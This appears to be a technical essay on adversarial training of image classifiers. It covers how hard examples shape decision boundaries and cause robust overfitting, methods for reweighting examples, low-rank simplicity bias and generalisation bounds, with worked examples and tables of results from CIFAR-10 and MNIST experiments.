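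In ordinary training, an example contributes little to further updates once the network classifies it correctly, and it may stay close to the boundary. The 2016 paper calls this loss of influence "evolutionary stalling". Its proposed remedy, Batch Adjusted Network Gradients (BANG), balances the contributions of the examples in each batch without adversarial training. The paper reports that BANG made networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 more stable and flattened the regions around training examples. The tests used random noise and adversarial examples, so they are only indirect evidence of a flatter boundary.

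An attack restores the easy examples' influence only temporarily. Suppose an easy input is at distance 1 from a linear boundary, a hard one is at distance 0.5, and the attack has a Euclidean radius of 0.4. When the weight vector has length 5, the scores under attack are 3 and 0.5, and the hard example affects the weights 8 times as strongly as the easy one. When the length reaches 20, the scores are 12 and 2, and the hard example's effect is about 19,000 times as strong.

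Li and colleagues had already shown that a Euclidean attack weaker than the largest margin leaves the final direction of the weights unchanged. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, prove a similar result and note that only the hardest examples, those with the smallest margins, determine this direction. Easy examples therefore gain influence mainly while the network still misclassifies attacked examples. In a deep network the effect is also less regular, because the attack lowers some scores much more than others.

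### Why a hard example can bend the boundary

A linear classifier's boundary is flat whatever the pulls on it, so the pull alone doesn't explain smoothness. A flexible classifier's boundary changes shape when the classifier has to fit an example that lies among examples of another class.

Suppose the inputs are points on a line. A hard example of class +1 is at 0, and every other example is in class −1, with the nearest at −0.3 and 0.3. An ordinary classifier can fit the hard example by assigning a small interval around 0 to class +1, which adds two boundary points.

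At a perturbation radius of 0.1, the pocket can still protect all three examples if its edges are between 0.1 and 0.2 from the centre. At a radius of 0.2, the pocket must extend at least 0.2 from the centre on each side to protect the hard example, but no more than 0.1 to protect the neighbours. A pocket wide enough for the hard example would leave both neighbours open to attack, while without a pocket only the hard example is misclassified. The classifier with the fewest errors under attack therefore has no pocket, and its boundary is simpler. This is consistent with Sanyal and colleagues' finding that networks adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 misclassified some unusual training images.

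If the network does fit the hard example, an attack makes its output steeper. Suppose the output is +1 at the hard example and −1 at its neighbours. Without an attack, the output can change over a distance of 0.3, so a slope of 6.7 is enough. With an attack of radius 0.1, the output must change over a distance of 0.1, which requires a slope of 20. For easy examples that are 2 apart, the same attack raises the required slope only from 1 to 1.1.

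Liu and colleagues prove a more general version for non-linear networks. They model difficulty as the variance of the label given the input, so the hardest inputs have the least predictable labels. If a network fits such data closely under attack, its Lipschitz constant, the steepest rate at which its output can change, must exceed a bound. This bound rises as the examples get harder, the perturbation radius grows, or the training error falls.

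Ramesh and colleagues illustrate the effect on the boundary in two dimensions. They measure an example's hardness by the length of the gradient of its loss with respect to the input, averaged over training. In a linear classifier, this length is the pull times the length of the weight vector, so within any one epoch the order of the examples is the same by either measure.

One experiment used 1,200 data points in six clusters, divided between two classes. A network with about 1.3 million parameters had a more curved plotted decision boundary after training on all the points than another network did after training on only the easiest 720.

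This is the most direct demonstration that hard examples bend a boundary, but it is only one pair of pictures, and both networks had ordinary training. Removing the hardest points also removes many points where the clusters overlap, which makes the problem easier. Without a third network trained on 720 random points, the comparison can't separate the effect of hardness from the effect of having less data.

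### Training on the easiest or hardest images

Liu and colleagues tested the effect of difficulty on photographs. For each CIFAR-10 training image, they averaged the loss under attack over all epochs. An image's difficulty score is the share of training images with a higher average loss, counting ties as half, so it is close to 1 for the easiest images and 0 for the hardest. Training a WideResNet instead of a ResNet-18 changed the scores by about 0.03 on average. Using clean images instead of attacked ones changed them by 0.17, so difficulty depends partly on the attack.

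They then trained a ResNet-18 for 200 epochs on the 10,000 easiest, random or hardest images, with equal numbers from each class. The ℓ∞ radius was 8/255. Robust test accuracy rose and then declined with random images, but did not decline with the easiest ones. Training failed with the hardest images, and robust test accuracy stayed near the 10% expected from guessing. Liu and colleagues plot the accuracies for the random and easiest subsets but do not state the values.

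Changing the learning rate or the optimiser didn't make training on the hardest images work. Some optimisers fitted those images better, but robust test accuracy still didn't rise clearly above chance. Training for 600 epochs didn't help either, and subsets of 20,000 house-number images from SVHN gave the same pattern.

Lee and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2026 and report the accuracies. They ranked images by how often networks misclassified them during training:

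| Training images | Ordinary training, clean | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest 10,000 | 78.46% | 61.63% | 39.56% |
| Hardest 10,000 | 77.60% | 19.92% | 8.68% |

The hardest images were almost as useful as the easiest for ordinary training. Some hard images are ambiguous or have wrong labels, but this result suggests that most contain patterns that predict the class of new images. The attack apparently disrupts those patterns, much as it does the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues described.

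Liu and colleagues also estimated an upper bound on each network's Lipschitz constant. These are the results for ℓ∞ attacks, in units of 10,000:

| Training images | Radius 2/255 | Radius 4/255 | Radius 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 5.91 | 6.06 | 14.54 |
| Random | 28.98 | 79.96 | 93.63 |
| Hardest | 72.42 | 117.60 | 567.24 |

At a radius of 8/255, the bound was 39 times as high for the hardest images as for the easiest, which supports the view that hard examples make a network less smooth. The bound also rose with the radius in every row, although the argument that adversarial training smooths networks might suggest the opposite. But the bound covers all inputs, including those far from any image, where the network may be very steep. It may also be far above the true constant, and it depends on the scale of the scores, which doesn't affect the decision boundary.

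### Robust overfitting

In 2020, Rice, Wong and Kolter described a problem now called robust overfitting, in which robust test accuracy falls late in adversarial training while robust training accuracy keeps rising. Ordinary training shows little or no comparable decline. They remedied it with early stopping, using a separate set of images to choose when to end training.

Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to hard examples. They trained a ResNet-18 on all of CIFAR-10 and tracked the loss on ten groups of images sorted by difficulty. The loss on the easiest group fell first. The loss on the harder groups fell fastest late in training, when robust test error was rising.

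Lee and colleagues saw the same timing. When they lowered the learning rate at epoch 100, robust training accuracy on the hardest 10,000 images began to rise and robust test accuracy began to fall. Training accuracy on the easiest 10,000 hardly changed. This may be because the imbalance of ordinary training had returned. By the pull calculation, if an easy example's score under attack has risen to 5 while a hard one's is still −1, the hard example pulls 109 times as strongly.

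Timing alone doesn't establish a cause, so Lee and colleagues also removed images from the training set:

| Images removed | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| Easiest 10,000 | 87.27% | 49.71% |
| Hardest 10,000 | 84.70% | 53.36% |

Removing the hardest fifth of the images raised robust accuracy by 1.6 points but lowered clean accuracy by 2.5. Removing more than a fifth reduced the gain in robust accuracy, as did training with a smaller radius.

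Another experiment compared networks trained with and without the hardest 5,000 images. The network trained with them classified up to 100% of them correctly under attack, while the one trained without them classified almost none correctly. The researchers conclude that adversarial training fits these images only by memorising them. Giving the same images random labels barely changed robust test accuracy, so their correct labels seem to add little to robustness.

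Lee and colleagues also prove that adding hard examples lowers robust accuracy in a simple linear model. But they assume that hard examples have no robust feature, only non-robust ones and a "memorization feature" that is reliable during training and fragile on new data. The proof therefore doesn't show whether real hard images lack robust features. Liu and colleagues found that adding harder images still improved robust accuracy if they stopped training early, so at least some hard images are useful.

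Yu and colleagues (2022) instead blamed robust overfitting on examples with small losses, and proposed a method to stop networks from overfitting them. This may not contradict Liu's account, even though easy examples usually have small losses, because Liu's measure averages an example's loss over all of training, and its current loss can be very different. Suppose a hard image has a loss of 3 for the first 100 epochs and 0.1 for the next 100, after the network has memorised it. Its average loss is 1.55, so Liu would count it as hard, but at epoch 150 it has a smaller loss than an easy image whose loss has been 0.3 throughout.

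The two accounts are therefore compatible if memorised hard images make up much of the small-loss group late in training. Lee and colleagues found high training accuracy on the hardest images, which makes this plausible, but I know of no direct measurement of the overlap. Fitting easy images too closely may also do some harm. Lee and colleagues found that robust accuracy fell when they removed easy images, but this doesn't rule out such harm, because a network can learn from an image without reducing the loss on that image as far as possible.

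### Limiting the influence of hard examples

Several training methods weaken the pull of hard examples while keeping them in the training set. Friendly adversarial training, which Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2020, stops the PGD attack on an example soon after the network misclassifies it. With the scores used earlier, the easy example's score still falls from 5 to 1, because the attack never causes a misclassification. The hard example's score stops just below 0 instead of falling to −3.5, so its pull is about 0.5 instead of 0.97. The hard example then pulls about 1.9 times as strongly as the easy one, instead of 3.6 times.

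Instance-adaptive training has a similar effect. It gives each example its own perturbation radius, which grows when the network resists the attack and shrinks when it doesn't. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.84 between an image's radius under this method and its difficulty score, so hard images mostly received weaker attacks. Self-adaptive training replaces fixed labels with a running average of the network's own predictions and gives less weight to uncertain examples. The hardest tenth of the images had an average weight of about 0.4, compared with nearly 1 for the easiest tenth. Both methods reduced robust overfitting.

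Liu and colleagues' own method weights each example by the probability that the network gives the correct class under attack. The easy and hard examples above get weights of 0.73 and 0.03, which change their pulls to 0.20 and 0.03. The easy example now pulls about seven times as strongly as the hard one. On CIFAR-10, this weighting raised the robust accuracy of a fast form of adversarial training from 44.48% to 46.15%. Using running averages as labels raised it to 51.17%. These comparisons measure accuracy, not smoothness.

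Geometry-aware reweighting does the opposite, giving more weight to examples that PGD can break in few steps. It seemed to improve robustness until other researchers broke it with an attack designed for it. Liu and colleagues take this as further support for their view, but the evidence is weaker because a single method can fail for other reasons.

Lee and colleagues instead soften the labels of hard examples. They rescale the difficulty measure to run from 0 for the easiest example to 1 for the hardest, and set

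target for the correct class = 1 − (1 − λ) × difficulty

where λ is the target for the hardest example. The remaining probability is shared among the other classes. If λ is 0.8, an example of medium difficulty has a target of 0.9. With two classes, its pull is then zero at a score of about 2.2 and reverses above that. At a score of −3.5, however, the pull is still 0.87. The method therefore does little to weaken an example that the network misclassifies badly, but discourages the network from fitting it with great confidence.

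On CIFAR-10, this raised robust accuracy from 51.80% to 54.03% under a strong adaptive attack, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Softening all the labels by the same average amount gave only 51.99%, so it matters which examples get the softer labels. On SVHN, accuracy rose from 52.88% to 76.53% under PGD but only from 35.20% to 42.01% under the stronger attack, so most of the apparent gain depended on the choice of attack. These results measure only accuracy, so they don't show that the boundary became smoother.

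Ramesh and colleagues take the simplest approach and train only on easy images. They compared the easiest 60% of the training images with a random 60%, using ResNet-18. For adversarial training they used TRADES, a variant that penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. The last two columns give robust accuracy:

| Data and training | Attack radius | Random images | Easiest images |
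|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.8/255 | 49.51% | 56.11% |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 0.8/255 | 24.45% | 31.88% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 8/255 | 46.27% | 48.01% |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial | 8/255 | 22.40% | 25.53% |

The gains are larger for ordinary training, but the attack there was only a tenth as strong. Easy images didn't always help. With ordinary training on 20% of CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 51.71% for easy images and 54.53% for random ones. The comparisons are between subsets of equal size, so they don't show whether easy images alone would do better than the full training set.

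They also counted how many of the 512 directions in a ResNet-18's last hidden layer account for 95% of the variance. The number was 12 after ordinary training and 143 after adversarial training. This complicates the claim that adversarial training simplifies the network, because the features in that layer can spread over many more dimensions even if easy examples smooth the boundary.

### Starting with a smaller perturbation radius

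Another approach changes the attack on all examples as training proceeds. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues prove in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (2020) that when the attack radius is large enough, the best linear classifier is constant, giving every input the same scores.

For two classes and an ℓ∞ attack, a short argument gives the same result. Let m be the average of yx over the training data, where y is +1 or −1. Because the logistic loss is convex, the average loss under attack is at least

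log(1 + exp(−w·m + ε‖w‖₁))

The product w·m is at most ‖w‖₁ times the largest absolute coordinate of m. If ε is at least that coordinate's absolute value, the exponent can't be negative, so the loss is at least log 2. Zero weights achieve log 2, so no other weights do better. In the earlier example with one strong and a hundred weak features, the largest coordinate of m is 1, which matches the radius above which every weight should be zero.

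The theorem doesn't apply to deep networks, but Liu, Salzmann and colleagues found a similar problem in them. With a large radius, the gradients early in training were small and the weights stayed near their starting values. Sometimes every ReLU unit in a layer gave zero for all the training data, which made the output constant and blocked learning in the layers before it. This was more likely in small networks.

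It may have caused the collapse of Mądry and colleagues' small MNIST networks. Other researchers have produced small robust networks by pruning large ones, so size isn't always the obstacle.

To avoid the problem, Liu, Salzmann and colleagues start with a small or zero radius and raise it gradually to the target, for example on a linear schedule. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this raised robust accuracy under 100 steps of PGD from 45.0% to 46.6%, with almost the same clean accuracy. Combining three networks saved at different points of training had a larger effect, raising robust accuracy to 51.1% with a constant radius and 51.5% with the linear schedule.

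A gradual schedule gives the network time to make some examples easy before they face the full attack. But the paper explains the benefit by the difficulty of optimisation, not by the balance between easy and hard examples. It measured how much the loss curves as the weights change, not the curvature of the boundary, and found that training with a larger radius ended at more sharply curved solutions. This effect may depend on the training procedure, since Feng and Paudice saw a downward drift with full-batch gradient descent.

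## Does simplicity explain generalisation?

When Lee and colleagues removed the hardest fifth of the CIFAR-10 training images, robust accuracy rose and clean accuracy fell. The same change can therefore improve one kind of generalisation and worsen another. Clean generalisation is accuracy on new images from the same source as the training images, and robust generalisation is accuracy on attacked versions of those images. Out-of-distribution generalisation is accuracy on images from a different source, or on images where a pattern that predicted the label in training no longer predicts it.

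There is a theoretical reason to expect simpler classifiers to generalise better, and gradient descent often finds low-rank solutions without any penalty on rank. But low rank seems to help mainly when the right answer is simple. Adversarial training also often widens the generalisation gap.

### Short descriptions and tighter bounds

A classifier can do well on its training data by luck. There are at most 2ᵇ classifiers that someone can describe in b bits, so when b is small there are fewer candidates that could be lucky. Suppose that we fix a code for describing classifiers before seeing any data, and then draw n independent training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier satisfies

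test error ≤ training error + √((b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

Low rank shortens the description. A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 262,144 weights. If its weight matrix has rank 10, we can write it as a 512 by 10 matrix times a 10 by 512 matrix, which together contain 10,240 numbers. With 8 bits per number, 50,000 training images and δ = 0.05, the second term of the bound falls from 381 percentage points to 75.

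Neither figure is much use, because an error rate can't exceed 100%. To guarantee a gap below 10 points, the whole classifier would have to fit into about 1,400 bits, or 180 numbers of 8 bits each. The calculation also assumes that rounding the numbers to 8 bits leaves the training error unchanged. A matrix with a low effective rank may still have full rank, so we would first have to remove its small singular values and check the training error again.

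The bound guarantees a small generalisation gap for a classifier with a short description, but a classifier with a long description may generalise just as well.

### Why gradient descent leans towards low rank

The bias towards low rank comes from multiplying layers together. Suppose that a network has to learn two numbers, 10 and 1, which stand for a strong and a weak direction of a matrix. A one-layer network learns each number w directly. A two-layer network learns it as a product w = uv. If u and v start out equal and t is the target, gradient descent with very small steps and a squared loss changes w at the rate

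2w(t − w)

so while w is small, it grows in proportion to its own size, and it grows faster when the target is larger. The following figures show how much of each target the networks have learned after one unit of training time, with every w starting at 0.0001:

| Network | Strong direction | Weak direction |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | 63% | 63% |
| Two layers | 99.98% | 0.07% |

The two-layer network almost finishes learning the strong direction before the weak one grows noticeably. If a few strong directions are enough to fit the training data, training can stop there, with a low-rank solution.

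*Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) lists several proofs of a low-rank bias in linear networks, which have no non-linear functions between their layers. In one example it cites, gradient descent minimises the rank while making the nuclear norm grow without limit. The bias is therefore not just a hidden nuclear-norm penalty like the one weight decay can impose.

Results for non-linear networks are scarcer. Huh and colleagues (2021) proposed in *The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks* that deeper networks favour representations with a lower effective rank, and reported that such solutions often generalise well on natural data. *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks* (2022) proves that an ℓ2 penalty on the weights of infinitely deep networks favours functions of low rank, under a definition of rank that includes non-linear functions. At suitable finite depths, the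 learned function can have about the same rank as the true function, which is a good reason to expect better generalisation.

But training can also favour a low-rank solution when a higher-rank one separates the classes by a wider margin. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (2026) studies a simplified model that treats the inputs to a network's last few layers as free variables. In one experiment with ten classes, training often ended at a low-rank solution, although a higher-rank one had a clearly larger gap between class scores relative to the size of the weights. The effective rank fell steadily with depth and rose with the size of the starting weights. The low-rank bias therefore comes at least partly from how training proceeds, and it can lead training away from the large score gaps that classical theory associates with good generalisation.

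### When low rank is the right answer

If gradient descent has a low-rank bias and another optimiser doesn't, comparing the two can show whether the bias helps. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, divides each weight's gradient by an estimate of that gradient's recent size. Weights with small gradients then change about as much at each step as weights with large ones, so strong directions no longer grow so much faster than weak ones.

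In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Singh (2026) compared nine optimisers on a problem with a known answer. The target was a 40 by 40 matrix of rank 3, which 231 numbers can describe. Singh gave the optimisers twice that many measurements of it, but the matrix has 1,600 entries, so infinitely many matrices fit the measurements perfectly. Singh recorded the distance between each solution and the target, divided by the size of the target.

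Gradient descent and three other optimisers had errors below 0.32 in every run. All four find solutions that don't depend on the coordinate system used for the space between the two factors. The five optimisers that adjust each coordinate separately all had errors above 0.33, and Adam's was between 0.56 and 0.58 at every learning rate with which it fitted the measurements. When Singh gradually replaced Adam's separate step sizes with a single shared one, the error fell from 0.57 to 0.20 and the effective rank fell too.

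This is good evidence that a low-rank bias can improve generalisation, since every solution fitted the data equally well. There were exceptions, though. One coordinate-wise optimiser recovered the target almost perfectly when the learning rate fell slowly enough, and one method that doesn't depend on the coordinates had an error of 0.61. The target was also designed to have rank 3, and Singh notes that the same bias gives worse results on other problems.

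### When a richer solution generalises better

Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, studied a problem where the best boundary is bent. The inputs form three round clusters in a plane, with one class in a single cluster on the left and the other in two clusters on the right, one above the other. Vasudeva and colleagues proved that gradient descent learns a straight vertical line, while a version of Adam without momentum learns a boundary that bends around the single cluster.

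In one of their settings, the cluster on the left is centred at (−0.375, 0) and those on the right at (0.225, 0.3) and (0.225, −0.3), with a standard deviation of 0.1. Applying the two boundaries from their theorem on test error to these clusters gives the following figures:

| Boundary | Smallest distance to a cluster centre | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.225 | 0.62% |
| Bent | 0.308 | 0.07% |

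The more complex boundary is both more accurate and farther from the centres, so here simplicity hurts clean generalisation and robustness alike.

Vasudeva and colleagues also compared Adam with stochastic gradient descent on six datasets in which a simple pattern usually predicts the label. The datasets include bird photographs whose background usually matches the species, and images from Shah and colleagues' work on simplicity bias, in which a digit is stacked on a photograph. Networks trained with Adam generalised better to the cases where the simple pattern failed. However, Vasudeva and colleagues' theory covers only two-layer networks on data designed to favour a bent boundary, and they say that simplicity bias can also improve clean generalisation.

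Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, trained groups of networks to represent inputs differently from one another. On images, these groups had better features for out-of-distribution data than groups trained independently, but the same approach gave no improvement in language modelling.

### How the amount of data changes the best rule

Whether simplicity helps may also depend on how much data there is. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as compression. A learner that wants to transmit the training labels has to send a rule, then correct the rule's predictions. The total cost in bits, apart from a part that is the same for every rule, is

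cost of describing the rule + N × extra bits per example

where N is the number of training examples. The description costs the same however much data there is, so a complex rule becomes worthwhile only when it saves enough bits over many examples.

Their experiments use handwritten digits, and the task is to tell small digits from large ones. The colour of a digit is a simple but unreliable clue, while its shape is a reliable one. Each image also has a watermark that reveals which group of images it came from. The watermarks improve predictions on the training groups but are hard to learn and may mislead on new groups. Suppose that the costs are as follows:

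| Rule | Description | Extra bits per example | Total, N = 1,000 | Total, N = 10,000 | Total, N = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 100 | 0.5 | 600 | 5,100 | 50,100 |
| Shape | 1,000 | 0.1 | 1,100 | 2,000 | 11,000 |
| Shape and watermark | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

With these figures, the colour rule has the lowest total below 2,250 examples, the shape rule between 2,250 and 90,000, and the rule with watermarks above that. Each change of rule improves clean generalisation, because the new rule predicts the labels better. The first change also improves out-of-distribution generalisation, but the second can make it worse. Marty and colleagues report that real networks moved between features in the order their theory predicts.

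This account explains why Singh and Vasudeva could reach opposite conclusions. A bias towards simplicity helps when the reliable rule is the simple one, as with Singh's rank-3 matrix, but hurts when the reliable rule is more complex and there is enough data to learn it.

### Small weights and low rank in ordinary networks

Another common explanation of generalisation is that training favours small weights. Goldblum and colleagues tested this by changing the penalty. Ordinary weight decay pulls the sum of the squared weights towards zero. Their alternative, norm-bias, pulls it towards a chosen positive value μ², using the penalty

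| (sum of squared weights) − μ² |

They first trained a network with weight decay, then set μ slightly above the norm that it reached. These are the average test accuracies on CIFAR-10 over ten runs, with standard errors between 0.05 and 0.09 points:

| Network | No penalty | Weight decay | Norm-bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 93.46% | 94.06% | 94.86% |
| DenseNet-40 | 89.26% | 92.27% | 92.49% |
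| MobileNetV2 | 92.88% | 92.88% | 93.50% |

The network with larger weights did better each time, although the gain for DenseNet-40 was small. All three networks use batch normalisation, which cancels much of the effect of scaling the weights. Weight decay may therefore help by changing the size of the training steps relative to the weights. Norm-bias also did better than weight decay in the two networks Goldblum and colleagues tried without batch normalisation.

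These results are good evidence that smaller weights aren't always better, but they provide little evidence about rank, because doubling every weight leaves the effective rank unchanged. From their rank experiments, which are more relevant, Goldblum and colleagues conclude that penalties favouring high rank often beat those favouring low rank. However, in the ordinary ResNet-18 in their robustness experiments, raising the rank reduced clean accuracy more than lowering it did.

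The 2026 experiments of Zhang and colleagues separate rank from clean generalisation more clearly. They compared two small transformers that had learned to add numbers modulo 67, meaning that the answer starts again from 0 after 66. They trained one with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. They obtained the other by sampling from all the weight settings with a given training loss, which favours the most common kind of solution. Both networks had the same weight norm and 100% test accuracy, but their effective ranks, by the entropy definition, were very different:

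| Matrix | AdamW | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Attention queries | 2.2 | 96.8 |
| Attention keys | 7.2 | 97.4 |
| First feed-forward layer | 48.1 | 116.1 |

Low rank was not necessary for perfect accuracy on this task. The higher-rank network also kept more of what it had learned. After both networks memorised 500 random examples, its accuracy on the original task was about 95%, compared with about 75% for the lower-rank network. But the researchers chose a sampled network with perfect test accuracy, so the comparison doesn't show that high-rank solutions usually generalise as well as low-rank ones.

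### Robust generalisation needs more data

Robust generalisation can be much harder than clean generalisation even when the best classifier is equally simple in both cases. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved this in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) for two classes with normal distributions and opposite means. The best classifier is linear, and the learner only has to estimate the mean.

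For example, let the inputs have 10,000 coordinates, each with mean +y or −y and a standard deviation of 5. A learner can estimate the weights by multiplying each training input by its label and averaging the results. With one training example, every weight is mostly noise, but the noise largely cancels when the classifier adds up the coordinates. An ℓ∞ attack takes away ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and in that sum the noise doesn't cancel. At ε = 0.5, the average signed scores are about

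| Training examples | Clean score | Lost to the attack | Score under attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 20,300 | −10,300 | 0% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 7,500 | 2,500 | over 99% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | practically 100% |

Clean accuracy is above 99.9% in every row. One example is therefore enough to classify clean inputs but useless against the attack.

Schmidt and colleagues prove that a learner needs a number of examples proportional to ε²√d for robust accuracy, where d is the number of coordinates, while one example is enough for clean accuracy. They also prove that no learning algorithm can do much better, so choosing a different classifier wouldn't remove the need for extra data. The proof assumes particular distributions. When every coordinate is −1 or +1, linear classifiers need even more data for robust accuracy, but a classifier that first rounds each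 coordinate needs only one example. Rounding is also the remedy in Nakkiran's construction, and adding a rounding step greatly reduced the data needed in experiments on MNIST.

On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network classified nearly all the attacked training images correctly but only 47% of the attacked test images. On MNIST, accuracy on attacked test images was around 90%, close to the accuracy on attacked training images.

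### The adversarial Rademacher bound

Rademacher complexity measures how easily a class of classifiers can fit noise, and is more refined than counting bits. We give each training example a random sign, +1 or −1, and find the classifier whose outputs agree best with the signs. The complexity is the average of this agreement over many random draws. A class with low complexity can't fit random signs well, so its classifiers' training error must be close to their test error.

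Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, extended this measure to classifiers under an ℓ∞ attack. For linear classifiers, the attack reduces each signed score by ε‖w‖₁, so the complexity rises by at most

ε × (largest allowed ‖w‖₁) / (2√n)

The 1/(2√n) comes from the random signs, which don't balance exactly in a finite sample. If we limit the Euclidean length of w to W, its ℓ1 norm can be as large as W√d, so the extra term grows with the dimension. Limiting the ℓ1 norm itself to W removes this dependence. Yin and colleagues prove that some dependence on the dimension is unavoidable unless we limit the ℓ1 norm, and that an attack never lowers the complexity.

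For a colour image with 3,072 values, √d is 55.4, so an ℓ1 limit makes the extra term about 55 times smaller than a Euclidean limit with the same W. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, an ℓ1 penalty narrowed the generalisation gap under attack. Because an ℓ1 penalty favours sparse weights, this result supports a limited version of the simplicity argument.

The type of attack matters here, as it did for sparsity. *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (2020) extends the analysis to other norms and shows when the extra dimension-dependent term appears. For example, a Euclidean attack lowers the signed score by ε‖w‖₂. If ‖w‖₂ ≤ W, the reduction is at most εW, whatever the dimension.

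The extra term also matters less than its growth with the dimension suggests, because the ordinary complexity grows with the dimension too. If a typical pixel value is 0.5 and the Euclidean length of w is at most W, the ordinary complexity is at most 0.5W√d/√n. An attack with ε = 8/255 adds at most 0.016W√d/√n, which is about 3% of that bound. This direct effect is too small to explain a gap as large as the one on CIFAR-10. The attack could have a larger effect through the weights if a classifier needs larger ones to fit the attacked training data.

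### Generalisation gaps in deep networks

Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, derived the first bound of this kind for deep networks under attack. They trained VGG-19, an image network with 19 layers, on CIFAR-10 with and without PGD at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255:

| Training | Images | Training error | Test error | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
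| Ordinary | Clean | 0% | 10.45% | 10.45 points |
| Adversarial | Clean | 0% | 26.34% | 26.34 points |
| Adversarial | Attacked | 0.02% | 58.92% | 58.90 points |
| Ordinary | Attacked | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

The last row shows why a small gap isn't enough. The ordinary network has no gap under attack because it gets every attacked image wrong, in training and in testing.

Adversarial training increased the clean gap by a factor of 2.5. The networks trained for 200 epochs and fitted nearly every attacked training image, so robust overfitting probably explains part of the robust gap, and stopping earlier would have reduced it. Xiao and colleagues report that newer methods have a robust accuracy of around 80% in training and 60% in testing, a gap of about 20 points.

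Their bound on the complexity is proportional to

(product of the layers' Frobenius norms) / (gap between class scores)

In 88 trained networks, this ratio was consistently larger after adversarial training. The ratio divides the norms by the score gap because multiplying all the scores by a constant would change the norms without changing any answers. Xiao and colleagues suggest that networks with small weights can't fit the attacked training images, and that the larger weights needed to fit them lead to poor generalisation.

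Multiplying the layers' norms exaggerates small differences. If adversarial training raised the norm of each of 19 layers by 10%, the product would be about six times as large. For the VGG networks on CIFAR-10, the resulting bounds on the error exceed 10⁹, although the error can't exceed 1. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and use the ratio only to compare networks.

Even as a comparison, it doesn't fully explain the table. The adversarially trained network has a larger robust gap than clean gap, although both are measured on the same weights. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to a constant that is higher in their adversarial bound than in the ordinary bound, but it is higher mainly because only the adversarial bound includes the network's width. Their lower bound on the adversarial complexity doesn't include the width, so that factor may come from the method of proof. A more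 natural explanation within the theory is that an attack shrinks the difference between class scores.

It is also unclear whether the larger weights cause the larger gap. Goldblum and colleagues found that slightly larger weights improved clean accuracy in ordinary training. When Xiao and colleagues increased weight decay, the weights shrank and the generalisation gap narrowed, but the networks also fitted the training data less well, which may explain part of the narrowing. At a weight decay of 0.01, training failed completely.

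Larger norms make it difficult to argue that adversarial training simplifies a network in the sense relevant to norm-based bounds, but we can't infer from them whether the weights have a higher rank.

### Does adversarial training regularise?

A regulariser is usually a change to training that reduces overfitting, typically by limiting what the network can learn. Adversarial training limits the network by penalising sharp changes in the output near the training images. In the VGG-19 experiment, however, it didn't reduce overfitting. The network still fitted all the clean training images, but with features that worked less well on new ones.

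Adversarial training may lower clean test accuracy because it discourages a network from using the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues described, even though those features help to classify new images. If the remaining features aren't enough to classify every training image, the network can still reach 100% training accuracy by memorising the difficult ones.

Adversarial training doesn't always widen the gap between training and test accuracy. When Sanyal and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet-50 with a Euclidean radius of 1, the gap on clean images was 4.4 percentage points, compared with 4.7 after ordinary training. Unlike VGG-19, the ResNet-50 didn't fit all the clean training images. Its accuracy on clean test images fell even though the gap barely changed.

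Oneto, Ridella and Anguita nevertheless argued in 2021, in *The Benefits of Adversarial Defence in Generalisation*, that defending against an attack gives a tighter generalisation bound. They reasoned that an attack makes random labels harder to fit. They tested linear classifiers on two pairs of handwritten digits, 0 against 1 and 5 against 6, with 100 training images per class. As the attack's Euclidean radius grew, their measure of complexity at first fell faster than the training error rose, and the sum of the two was smallest at an intermediate radius. They did not claim that the defended classifiers were more accurate.

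This seems to contradict Yin and colleagues' proof that an attack never lowers the complexity. The two groups calculate different things. Yin and colleagues keep the attack aimed at the true labels and measure how well the resulting losses can match random signs. Oneto and colleagues aim the attack at random labels instead, and define the complexity as

1 − 2 × (lowest loss under attack on random labels)

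They treat the two definitions as equivalent, which is true only when there is no attack. Suppose an attack fools every classifier in a class on every input. The loss under attack is then 1 on both training and test data. The formula gives a complexity of 1 − 2 = −1, and adding this to the training loss of 1 gives an upper bound of about zero on the test loss, which is actually 1. The bound therefore isn't valid in general, and the result of Yin and colleagues is the more reliable guide.

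The idea behind it still has some support, because adversarial training did not fit some of the randomly labelled images in Sanyal and colleagues' MNIST experiment. Training against an attack can therefore make wrong labels harder to memorise, although no valid bound yet turns this into a guarantee.

### Where adversarial examples have helped

Adversarial examples can improve accuracy on clean images when they supplement clean training images instead of replacing them. *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie et al., 2019) introduced AdvProp, which trains one network on both kinds of image but gives each kind its own batch normalisation, so the network can learn from both without mixing their statistics. At test time, the network uses only the normalisation for clean images.

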